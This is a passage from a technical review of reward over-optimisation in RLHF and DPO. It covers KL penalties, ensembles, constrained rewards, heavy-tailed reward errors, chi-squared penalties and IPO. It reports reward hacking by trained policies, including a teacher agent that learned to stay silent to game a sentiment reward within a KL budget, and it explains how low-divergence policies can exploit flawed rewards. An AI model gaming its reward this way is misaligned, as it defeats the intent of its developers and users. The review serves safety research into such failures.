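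Ensembles can't reveal errors that all their members share, and Coste and colleagues' five proxies started from the same pretrained model and used the same training data. Their PPO results also do not show whether the penalty does more than early stopping, because they compared gold rewards after a fixed amount of training rather than at equal KL. Their KL values aren't comparable with those of Gao and colleagues either, because Coste and colleagues measured PPO's divergence with k2. If they applied k2 to whole responses, a log-ratio of 10 would count as 50 nats.

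Another replication, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), reproduced the rise and fall of gold reward under PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. It also tested an ensemble that uses less compute, a single reward model with three output layers, which reached about the same gold reward as three separate models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for ensembles, based on how much gold reward a policy loses when it is optimal for the proxy rather than for the gold reward.

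Fresh human comparisons also add information. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that developers retrain the reward model k times, that a and b stay the same, and that each round covers a distance of d/k. Adding up the PPO curve over the rounds gives d·(a − b·log d + b·log k), which is b·d·log k more than a single round gives. In the illustrative example, two rounds would raise the gold reward at d = 7.39 from 1.48 to 2.50. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction and expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

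### Constraints on the reward

Developers can limit the proxy reward itself instead of limiting divergence. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, proposed this for systems that combine several reward models. They train the policy to reach but not exceed a proxy point, their term for the value beyond which more proxy reward means worse performance.

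In their most successful method, the policy minimises its KL divergence from the reference while each proxy reward has to equal its target θ. The algorithm enforces each target with a multiplier μ, which it adjusts during training. For one reward, the policy maximises

−KL(π_θ‖π_ref) + μ·(E[r] − θ).

With μ positive and fixed, dividing by μ gives the usual objective with β = 1/μ, plus a constant. The ideal solution is therefore still π*, and the target determines β. In the example with A, B and C, a target of 1.06 for the expected proxy reward gives β = 1. The constraint sets how far to optimise when there is one reward model, and when there are several it also balances them against each other, which a single β cannot do.

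Moskovitz and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 on everyday dialogue. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of gold reward, they used an evaluation score that averaged other automatic measures of wording and variety. This score rose and then fell as either reward increased. Because the two rewards were correlated, the pair of reward values with the highest evaluation score differed from the values where the score peaked when each reward was optimised alone.

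The method ended training with a better evaluation score than PPO with an adaptive KL penalty, even though PPO had the same number of preliminary runs for tuning its reward weights. It also stayed more stable when training ran three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too high or too low made the results worse.

Finding the proxy points requires the evaluation score, so the method needs the same kind of information as choosing β or a stopping point. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the computation needed by searching for the targets during a single run. They used a small model and automatic measures, without human ratings, so their results are a weaker test of over-optimisation than the experiments with large gold reward models.

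### Newer experiments that vary the penalty

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary β or remove the KL penalty, and evaluate the result using something other than the training reward. Together, they don't support a general rule that the penalty should be strong or weak.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), weaker regularisation led to a higher peak gold score, measured as an Elo rating from pairwise comparisons. The experiment used an online form of DPO, which can also over-optimise. In this form, the policy keeps writing new responses for a proxy judge to compare. The peak score rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, the lowest value tested, and the smoothed KL at those peaks was 0.061 and 0.887. If the KL penalty acts like early stopping, the larger values of β stopped these policies well before the gold score could peak. The smoothed KL values are too imprecise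 to show whether the gold score at equal KL also depended on β.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared three values of β, and the middle one, 0.03, gave the best final results on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. This is consistent with performance peaking at an intermediate β, but the experiment changed the exploration weight along with β, so the penalty may not be the only cause.

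*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the KL penalty with alternatives on Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Training without regularisation usually improved only modestly on the SFT model, while adding a KL penalty gave decent results. Gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients instead of divergence from a reference, usually did best, by the widest margin with weak reward models. With the strongest reward model, a KL penalty with periodic resets of the reference policy did slightly better. These results show that a KL penalty can help against a flawed reward, but so can a method that doesn't penalise divergence from a reference.

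*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) shows the risk of choosing β by the training reward. The policy was rewarded for giving similar answers to paraphrases of the same question. On long answers with no known solution to check against, it could earn this reward by giving similar generic answers, and a β of 0.05 prevented this. The training reward kept rising as β fell, so choosing β by that reward would have meant removing the penalty. When the reward also included a check against correct answers, training worked without a penalty.

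When a reliable checker scores the answers, there is less over-optimisation for the KL penalty to prevent. *AGPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Its single-attempt accuracy on MATH was 77.2% with no penalty (β = 0), 76.8% at β = 0.0005 and 76.3% at β = 0.001. Without the penalty, performance still declined noticeably after hundreds of updates, so it mattered when training stopped.

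None of these experiments compares sequence-level and per-token penalties on gold reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) includes a "per-token KL penalty" among its baselines, but adds it to PPO's reward, which normally makes it sequence-level. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty coefficient for PPO and for a method that estimates the value of each token. The two methods reached similar rewards at a given KL, but these rewards were a reward model's scores on held-out prompts, which test whether the policy generalises to new prompts but not whether the reward model is right. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) relaxes the penalty on tokens where the model is uncertain. This did slightly better than a uniform penalty, but the task was arithmetic, with no learned reward to exploit.

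Gao and colleagues found that gold reward depended only on KL when the penalty was part of the reward. If this holds for both sequence-level and per-token penalties, they would produce the same curve of gold reward against KL and differ only in how far along it the policy moves. It may not hold, because the two penalties can lead the policy to diverge at different points in a response. A test would therefore need to compare them at equal proxy reward as well as at equal KL.

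## Can a model exploit a flawed reward while staying close to the reference?

A model can, in principle, exploit a flawed reward while staying close to the reference. A rare behaviour can become common at a KL divergence of only a few nats, so a low divergence doesn't rule out large changes in what the model does. Three papers from 2024 analyse when a flawed reward would favour such changes. They prove more about whether such policies exist than about whether training would produce them.

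### The price of a rare behaviour

Suppose a fraction p of the reference policy's responses to a prompt show some behaviour. The cheapest way for the policy to show it every time is to copy the reference policy but discard all other responses. Each remaining response becomes 1/p times as probable as before, so every log-ratio equals log(1/p), and

KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = log(1/p).

A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 therefore costs 9.2 nats. Over a 500-token response, that is only 0.018 nats per token.

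Showing the behaviour only some of the time is cheaper still. If the policy shows it in a fraction α of responses and otherwise follows the reference policy, the divergence is

α·log(α/p) + (1 − α)·log((1 − α)/(1 − p)).

For the same behaviour, this comes to 3.9 nats at α = 0.5 and 0.6 nats at α = 0.1.

The reward advantage a behaviour needs to outweigh the KL penalty depends on β. In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation, a reward advantage *a* multiplies the odds of the behaviour by e^(*a*/β). At β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.92 raises a behaviour from 1 in 10,000 responses to half of all responses, and 1.38 raises it to 99%.

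A limit on total KL also doesn't restrict where in the response the policy diverges. Suppose the behaviour starts with an unusual token, such as a word in another language, and the reference policy would continue the same way after it. Raising that token's probability from 0.01% to 100% then uses 9.2 nats, and the later tokens add nothing. A cap of 0.018 nats at every position allows about the same total over 500 tokens, but it would let the policy raise the first token's probability only to about 0.6%.

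Capping the divergence at each token is less effective when the policy can switch to exploiting the reward at any position. If the policy raises the chance of switching from 0.01% to 0.6% at each of 500 positions, about 95% of responses will switch at some point. A per-token penalty doesn't impose such a cap, so the policy can still diverge sharply at one position if the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

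### A few extreme responses

How much reward a rare response can bring depends on the reward model's errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error, and study how quickly the probability of very large values falls. A distribution is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) falls more slowly than any exponential as x increases, meaning that e^(sx)·P(X > x) grows without limit for every s > 0.

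For example, suppose the proxy reward follows a power law under the reference policy, exceeding t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. The average reward is 1.5, and responses that score above t average 1.5t. Now let the policy produce responses that score above t with probability 1/√t, keeping their relative proportions, and otherwise follow the reference policy.

| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t, reference | Probability of exceeding t, policy | Expected proxy reward | KL (nats) |
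|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6 | 10% | 16 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 10^−12 | 1% | 151 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−18 | 0.1% | 1,501 | 0.034 |
| 100,000,000 | 10^−24 | 0.01% | 15,001 | 0.0045 |

If rewards under the reference have a power-law tail, a policy can raise its expected reward without limit while its KL divergence from the reference shrinks towards zero. An extreme response contributes to the divergence roughly the logarithm of its rarity under the reference, multiplied by how often the policy produces it. Under a power law, that logarithm grows very slowly with reward, so the policy can produce increasingly high-reward responses less and less often. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to the reward t. Producing responses with reward t about 1/t of the time then adds roughly the same divergence whatever the value of t, so the divergence doesn't shrink.

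Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy reaches any target average reward while staying within any KL limit above zero. The result covers language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and next-token probabilities can reproduce any distribution over finished texts. For such rewards, the KL-penalised objective has no maximum, however large the penalty coefficient β is.

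If the gold reward is light-tailed, a policy whose KL approaches zero can't change the average gold reward much. The proxy reward can then become very large while the responses are no better than the reference policy's. In the last row of the table, 9,999 responses in 10,000 would be just as good as before. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

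A model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards are bounded. The argument still matters in practice if the rewards are heavy-tailed up to very large values.

#### When the penalty is enough

Regularisation works much better if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, like the normally distributed noise considered earlier. If the gold reward is also normally distributed and both have a variance of 1, the optimum π* raises the average gold reward and the average error by 1/β each, at a divergence of 1/β² nats. Lowering β therefore raises the average gold reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues state this result for light-tailed errors in general, but it holds only if the tails are lighter than exponential, because with an exponential tail the objective has no maximum once β is small enough.

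It also matters whether the proxy's errors are independent of the gold reward. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the gold reward is normally distributed, and the proxy has large random errors when the gold reward is between −1 and 1 but is exactly right elsewhere. The errors average zero at every level of gold reward. Yet selecting for very high proxy rewards mostly finds responses with large errors, so the gold reward can't keep rising. The paper gives its limit as 0, but the limit is actually 1, because a higher gold reward within that range still helps a response reach a very high proxy reward.

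A bounded reward also rules out the heavy-tailed exploit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in average reward to √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence in nats. At 0.0045 nats, the limit is less than 0.05. This bound applies to the pass-or-fail rewards common in RLVR. Clipping a learned reward also bounds it, but can introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would have no reason to take huge losses into account if its reward were clipped.

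#### Real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were close to a normal distribution, as were the Pythia model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify.

They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for the chat model's own texts, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model, and its average reward would be only 0.026 higher. With the same divergence, a policy could instead produce only the highest-scoring 1 in about 600,000 of the chat model's ordinary responses.

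These results make the extreme version of the problem unlikely for these two models. They are weaker evidence about errors, because Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the reward rather than of its error, and a stronger search might find higher scores. The results also mean that the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, meaning that responses that exploit the reward model tend to be bad.

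### A reference policy that is only an imitation

So far we have assumed that the reference policy is a safe starting point. In practice, it is usually a model trained to imitate human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that keeping a policy close to this model doesn't keep it close to the people the model imitates.

Imitation training keeps KL(people‖imitator) small. This divergence is large if the imitator misses things people do, but it increases only slightly if the imitator gives a small probability to things they never do. If people never take some action and the imitator takes it 0.5% of the time, the divergence is only 0.005 nats. A policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence of ln 200 ≈ 5.3 nats from the imitator and an infinite divergence from people.

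Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator, Solomonoff induction. It considers every computable way of predicting the data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that predicts people's past behaviour well. Another program makes identical predictions until some event happens for the first time, and then predicts that the person will pursue the reward.
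2. Past data can't distinguish the two programs, because the event hasn't happened yet.
3. If the second program is Δ bits longer, the imitator gives it a weight of at least 2^−Δ relative to the first. It must therefore leave some probability for the switch.
4. A policy can wait for the event and then pursue the reward. By the log(1/p) calculation, this costs at most about Δ·ln 2 nats, or 13.9 nats if Δ is 20.

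The bound doesn't grow with how long the policy pursues the reward. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the bound extremely slowly.

The conclusion holds only if the near-optimal policy for the flawed reward is harmful, a short program can describe it, and the agent can find it. Solomonoff induction is also impossible to compute, and a trained language model only loosely resembles it. The proof is therefore a reason not to expect better imitation alone to make a KL limit safe, but it does not predict how current models will behave.

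#### The silent teacher

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and was also the reference policy. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

In one experiment, an ordinary KL penalty was either too weak once the agent found a high-reward strategy or so strong that the agent never learned one. The researchers therefore built a policy whose total divergence from the reference over the conversation couldn't exceed a fixed limit, either 10 or 20 nats.

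With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to leave the teacher's lines empty. The student usually gave an empty reply, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The first few empty lines used much of the KL budget. After that, Mixtral gave further silence a high probability because it fit the pattern of the conversation, so continuing it added very little KL. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies and so more reward. With 10 nats, the agent moved in the same direction but couldn't reliably get empty replies from the student.

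GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as a judge, preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. Lengthening the conversation while keeping the same total KL budget lowered the divergence per token but did not weaken the effect. Empty lines were about as frequent as in the shorter conversation at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to watch total KL.

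The experiment is good evidence that a modest KL budget allows a lasting change in behaviour. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond to a student's remarks with repeated silence even that often. This is a reasonable guess, but it is less secure because they had no measurements of real conversations. The experiment also doesn't test the assumption that high-reward policies are simple, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward.

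#### Giving low probability to doubtful actions

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as the reference policy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

If the true demonstrator is in the set, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the demonstrator. Nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all its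 members might miss the same possibility.

### Actions and the situations they lead to

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy reward as one that has a positive correlation, r, with the gold reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less gold reward than the reference policy. By this definition, a policy whose gold reward has passed its peak but is still above the reference policy's has over-optimised without hacking the reward.

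In one simulation, self-driving cars merge onto a motorway. The proxy reward is average speed, and the gold reward is higher when the average journey is shorter. The two rewards are correlated under ordinary driving. The policy optimised for the proxy permanently stops a car on the slip road, so traffic on the motorway moves faster, but the cars behind the stopped car never arrive.

RLHF penalises a policy for choosing differently from the reference policy in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing the policies' occupancy measures instead, which record how often each policy reaches a situation and takes each action there. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy could give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step and still send the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Training with an occupancy penalty improved on the reference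 policy in this simulation, but training with an action penalty did not, whether it used KL or another divergence.

Small per-step differences from the reference can add up to a large difference in outcomes. Suppose that at each step the reference policy has a 1% chance of moving a patient into an irreversible, dangerous state, and the trained policy has a 2% chance. While the patient is safe, the KL divergence between the policies is only 0.004 nats per step. After 50 steps, the probability that the patient is in danger is 39% under the reference policy and 64% under the trained one.

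Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalising the average action divergence per step can't in general guarantee against reward hacking. In this example, the divergence summed over the steps is 0.12 nats, about the same as the divergence between the two policies' chances of danger after 50 steps. Much of the problem therefore arises because a small average adds up to a larger total, as in the silent-teacher experiment.

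#### What carries over to text

When a language model writes a single response, the situation is the prefix, and only one sequence of tokens leads to each prefix. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the summed KL between next-token distributions then equals the KL between occupancy measures, provided both use the same discounting. Replacing a KL penalty on actions with one on occupancy measures therefore changes nothing for ordinary RLHF with a sequence-level penalty.

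The equality can fail when a model uses tools or talks with people over several turns. Many different transcripts can leave a database in the same damaged state, and a penalty on tokens can't distinguish those transcripts from harmless changes of wording. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between action and occupancy penalties to matter more for such models. Kwa and colleagues point out that switching to an occupancy penalty does not by itself solve the heavy-tail problem, because their result also holds for KL between occupancy measures.

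### Why χ² is stricter than KL

The other part of Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal replaces KL with χ² (chi-squared) divergence,

χ²(π_θ‖π_ref) = E[π_θ/π_ref − 1], averaged over the policy's samples.

KL divergence uses the logarithm of the probability ratio between the model and the reference, while χ² divergence uses the ratio itself. If a model always shows a behaviour that the reference shows with probability p, its χ² divergence is at least 1/p − 1. For a 1-in-10,000 behaviour, that is 9,999, while the KL divergence can be as low as 9.2 nats.

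This leads to a guarantee. Measure each reward's gain over the reference policy in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Then

gold gain ≥ (1/r)·(proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)),

where χ² compares occupancy measures. With r = 0.9, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.8, the gold reward must rise by at least 0.40 standard deviations. With a proxy gain of 0.3, the right-hand side is negative and the gold reward could fall. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases where improvement is possible but no policy can make the right-hand side positive, so the guarantee protects against harm more reliably than it identifies improvements.

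Their proof also implies that the proxy gain cannot exceed √χ² standard deviations of the proxy reward. Limiting χ² therefore prevents the heavy-tailed trick whenever that reward has finite variance. In the power-law example, the standard deviation is 0.87, so a policy limited to χ² = 1 could gain at most 0.87. The χ² divergences of the policies in that table rise from about 10^4 to 10^16 as their KL falls from 1.06 to 0.0045 nats. But limiting χ², like limiting KL, also restrains changes that people would want.

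Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, with a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model and an 8-billion-parameter gold one. They tried nine penalty strengths for each divergence, with five random seeds per strength.

| | Median gold reward at the best strength | Strengths that beat the reference policy | Range of win rates over the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
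| No penalty | 9.16 | | |
| KL | 16.81 | 2 of 9 | 12% to 54% |
| χ² | 16.94 | 5 of 9 | 52% to 54% |

The reference policy's gold reward was 16.37. At their best, the two penalties gave similar medians, but χ² had the clearer advantage of working across a wider range of strengths and more consistently across seeds.

The KL runs used k3 in the loss, where its average gradient is that of forward KL. Differentiating the χ² loss gives the same gradient plus half the gradient of χ². The comparison is therefore evidence for adding a stronger penalty on responses that are rare under the reference policy, but it does not compare χ² with the reverse-KL penalty in InstructGPT's reward.

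### What training actually finds

Policy-gradient training may be unable to reach a policy that exists in theory, because it reinforces only the responses it samples. In 100,000 responses sampled from the reference policy, a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear about ten times. One with a probability of 10^−12, as in the second row of the power-law table, would almost certainly never appear. To reach such a rare behaviour, training would have to pass through a series of intermediate behaviours, each common enough to sample and each earning more reward than the last.

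Kwa and colleagues accept that their low-divergence policies are only one family of high-scoring solutions. They think training would more likely increase both reward and divergence, in which case the gold reward might rise too. They are more worried about systems that adjust β to hold KL at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Once the proxy reward is large, training might raise it more easily by making the policy's rare exploits more extreme, while its other responses get worse, than by improving its ordinary responses. They support this with a simple model, not a training run.

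The silent teacher shows that training can find an exploit within a fixed KL budget, although Cohen and colleagues helped the training by raising the budget gradually. They also discarded one of their four 10-nat runs because it earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it was reasonable for studying well-optimised agents, but the run shows that the same set-up did not always produce one.

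Chance similarly affected Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model runs. At the best KL strength, five runs used the same objective with different seeds, but one hacked the reward and won only 12% of comparisons with the reference policy. Their results don't include that run's KL divergence, so it may have drifted far from the reference policy instead of exploiting the reward while staying close to it.

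## What does the KL term in DPO constrain, and does DPO over-optimise?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's comparisons of responses, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its derivation starts from the KL-regularised objective, but its loss controls only the log-ratios of responses in the training data. The policy can still move far from the reference on responses outside that data. In experiments, the policy's quality rises and then falls as the divergence grows, much as in RLHF.

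### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the rearranged formula for the regularised optimum π*, in which the reward of a response is β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model of preferences, which InstructGPT's reward model also uses, gives the probability that a person prefers y_w to y_l as σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Both rewards contain β·log Z(x), which depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it cancels:

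r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β·[log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))].

This makes the method practical, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 by replacing π* with the policy being trained, π_θ, and fitting it to the comparisons as one would fit a reward model. The loss for one comparison is

−log σ(β·m),

where the margin m is the log-ratio of y_w minus the log-ratio of y_l. The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference, so m starts at 0 and the loss at ln 2 = 0.693.

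The implicit reward of a response is β times its log-ratio. Any policy is the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective for its own implicit reward, because multiplying π_ref by exp(implicit reward/β) recovers the policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) proves this for a wider class of divergences. This property does not prevent drift, since even a policy that gives 99% of its probability to a response outside the data is optimal for its own implicit reward.

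Reverse KL is an average over the policy's own responses, but DPO generates none during training. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that DPO matches RLHF if the implicit reward is right for every response. Training on comparisons can at best make the implicit reward accurate on average for responses like those in the data.

### What β means in DPO

The comparisons fix the scale of DPO's implicit reward, and therefore the meaning of β, because the difference in implicit reward between two responses represents the log odds that a person prefers the first. If 75% of people prefer y_w and the data reflect this, the loss is lowest when β·m = ln 3, so the margin m is about 11 nats at β = 0.1 and 110 nats at β = 0.01.

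β also determines how long a comparison keeps pushing on the policy. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has size β·σ(−β·m). Once the margin reaches 50 nats, the push has fallen to about 1% of its starting strength at β = 0.1, but only to 76% at β = 0.01. A larger β therefore stops training from widening the margin much further, at least on pairs in the data.

### The same loss for very different policies

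Suppose the reference policy gives y_w a log-probability of −40 and y_l a log-probability of −42. Training with β = 0.1 lowers these to −45 and −57. The log-ratios are −5 and −15, so the margin is 10 nats and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313. The preferred response is now about 150 times less probable.

| | Log-ratio of y_w | Log-ratio of y_l | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
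| Preferred response rises | +5 | −5 | 10 | 0.313 |
| Both fall | −5 | −15 | 10 | 0.313 |
| Both fall much further | −30 | −40 | 10 | 0.313 |

When both responses lose probability, it must go to other responses, and the loss does not determine which ones. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C had reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the data compare only A and B, and people prefer B with log odds of 1. At β = 1, the loss is lowest whenever B is 1.36 times as probable as A. A policy with probabilities of 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10 for A, B and C meets this condition at a reverse KL of 0.11 nats, and one with 0.004, 0.006 and 0.99 meets it at 2.23 nats. If C had a reference probability of 10^−12 instead, a policy that nearly always gave C would have a reverse KL of about 27 nats.

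In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) prove that the loss can have infinitely many minima that assign probability to responses outside the data. They also trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree, using three demonstrations and one preference. DPO and two related methods moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the training data at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Repeated DPO runs distributed this probability differently.

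#### Why falling probabilities are not always bad

A language model can't set the probability of each response separately, because all of them depend on the same parameters. How training changes the probabilities of unseen responses therefore depends on how the model generalises. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses whose scores must be evenly spaced, so that raising the second above the first raises the third even more. If all three start at a probability of 1/3 and training sets their scores to 0, 1 and 2, the probabilities become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The first two responses both become less probable, even though training compared only those two. Whether this is an improvement or a failure depends on whether the third response really is the best.

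Rafailov and colleagues give another reason to expect the probability of preferred responses to fall. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on these responses first, so they resemble its own samples. The average log-ratio on preferred responses therefore approximates the average over the reference model's samples, which is exactly −KL(π_ref‖π_θ) and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted quality against this estimate of forward KL, quality rose at first and fell only later. A fall in the probability of preferred responses is therefore a sign that the policy has moved away from the reference model, but not necessarily that its quality has dropped.

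### When one response always wins

If everyone prefers y_w to y_l, the Bradley–Terry model can match this only with an infinite difference in reward. The DPO loss then keeps falling however large the margin grows, for any β. Azar and colleagues raised this objection when they proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports their argument that near-certain preferences lead DPO to fit the data at the expense of the KL term.

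The problem also arises where people would disagree, because every preference looks certain if the dataset has only one verdict for each pair. In RLHF, a separate reward model often smooths over such data before the policy receives any reward. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), losing this step removes an important source of regularisation.

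IPO changes what the policy maximises. Instead of a Bradley–Terry reward, it uses the probability that a person would prefer the policy's response to one from a fixed policy μ:

E[P(y ≻ y′)] − β·KL(π_θ‖π_ref), with y from π_θ and y′ from μ.

A probability can't rise by more than 1, so the policy that maximises this objective has a reverse KL of at most 1/β nats. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) contrasts this with DPO, whose unbounded implicit reward can outweigh the KL term. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the KL coefficient in IPO as 1/β, so a larger β in that paper means a weaker penalty.

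Like DPO, IPO has a loss that needs only fixed comparisons:

(m − 1/(2β))².

A small example shows where the target comes from. Suppose μ gives y_w and y_l equally often and people always prefer y_w. If a comparison between identical responses counts as half a win, y_w beats a response drawn from μ 75% of the time and y_l does so 25% of the time. Dividing the gap of 0.5 by β gives the target, 1/(2β).

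If only a share p of people prefer y_w, the loss averages over conflicting labels and the best margin is (2p − 1)/(2β). The table gives the best margins in nats at β = 0.1.

| Share preferring y_w | 60% | 75% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.1 | 11.0 | 46.0 | No limit |
| IPO | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports a synthetic experiment by Azar and colleagues on choices among a few options, in which DPO could overfit and IPO did not. The table also shows that the same β constrains the policy more under IPO, even when preferences are divided.

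IPO's fixed target can be too small to correct a large error in the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO trains the log-probability gap between the better and worse responses towards the reference model's gap plus 1/(2β). If the reference gives the worse response a log-probability 8 nats higher, a margin of 1/(2β) = 5 still leaves that response about 20 times as probable as the better one.

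IPO limits the gap between the two log-ratios but doesn't constrain their overall level. Log-ratios of −30 and −35 satisfy it as well as 2.5 and −2.5, because both pairs differ by 5. *Preference as Reward* makes the same criticism. Song and colleagues prove that IPO, like DPO, can produce a policy with unbounded reverse KL when the reference policy doesn't cover every possible response.

### Quality rises and then falls

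In DPO, the proxy is the implicit reward, which changes along with the policy. Researchers therefore look for over-optimisation by tracking quality as the KL divergence grows. Rafailov and colleagues did this with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They tried seven values of β for each of DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops increasing the margin once it reaches a fixed size. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

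With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Smaller values of β led to larger divergences, so β restrains the policy in practice, even though the loss doesn't guarantee a limit. DPO and SLiC behaved similarly. IPO ended at lower divergences and over-optimised less, and with the largest model its win rate declined little or not at all. Part of this advantage may come from comparing the methods at equal β. In the form of IPO that Rafailov and colleagues give, the target margin is 1/β, which is twice the usual target but still below DPO's.

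With a loose constraint, most runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data (about 180 updates at a batch size of 128), then got worse as the divergence kept growing. Because the decline began during the first pass, repeated exposure to the same examples can't explain it. Each run had only four intermediate checkpoints, so the exact position of each peak is uncertain.

The smallest model reached much higher divergences under the same settings and started to over-optimise almost immediately. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that policy size barely affected where gold reward peaked, while a larger reward model delayed the decline. The two findings are compatible because in DPO a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

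Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao and colleagues' PPO curve to their results, with win rate in place of gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL, the form of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the PPO curve. The results therefore support a hump-shaped relationship between win rate and √KL but don't establish a particular formula. Gemma2-2B showed similar trends when trained with DPO and SLiC on a different dataset of conversations.

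#### Length is only part of the problem

DPO often makes responses longer, because people and automatic judges tend to prefer longer ones. Rafailov and colleagues tested whether this increase in length explains over-optimisation by adding a length correction when training the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The correction changed the trade-off between KL and quality, but it did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse, so the policy must have been exploiting other features too.

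They also measured how well length alone predicted a response's log-ratio. It predicted best for the smallest model and for runs with a tight KL constraint. They hypothesise that a model with little capacity, or one held close to the reference model, relies on the simplest feature that separates good responses from bad ones. If so, a larger β could reduce over-optimisation overall while making more of the remainder due to length.

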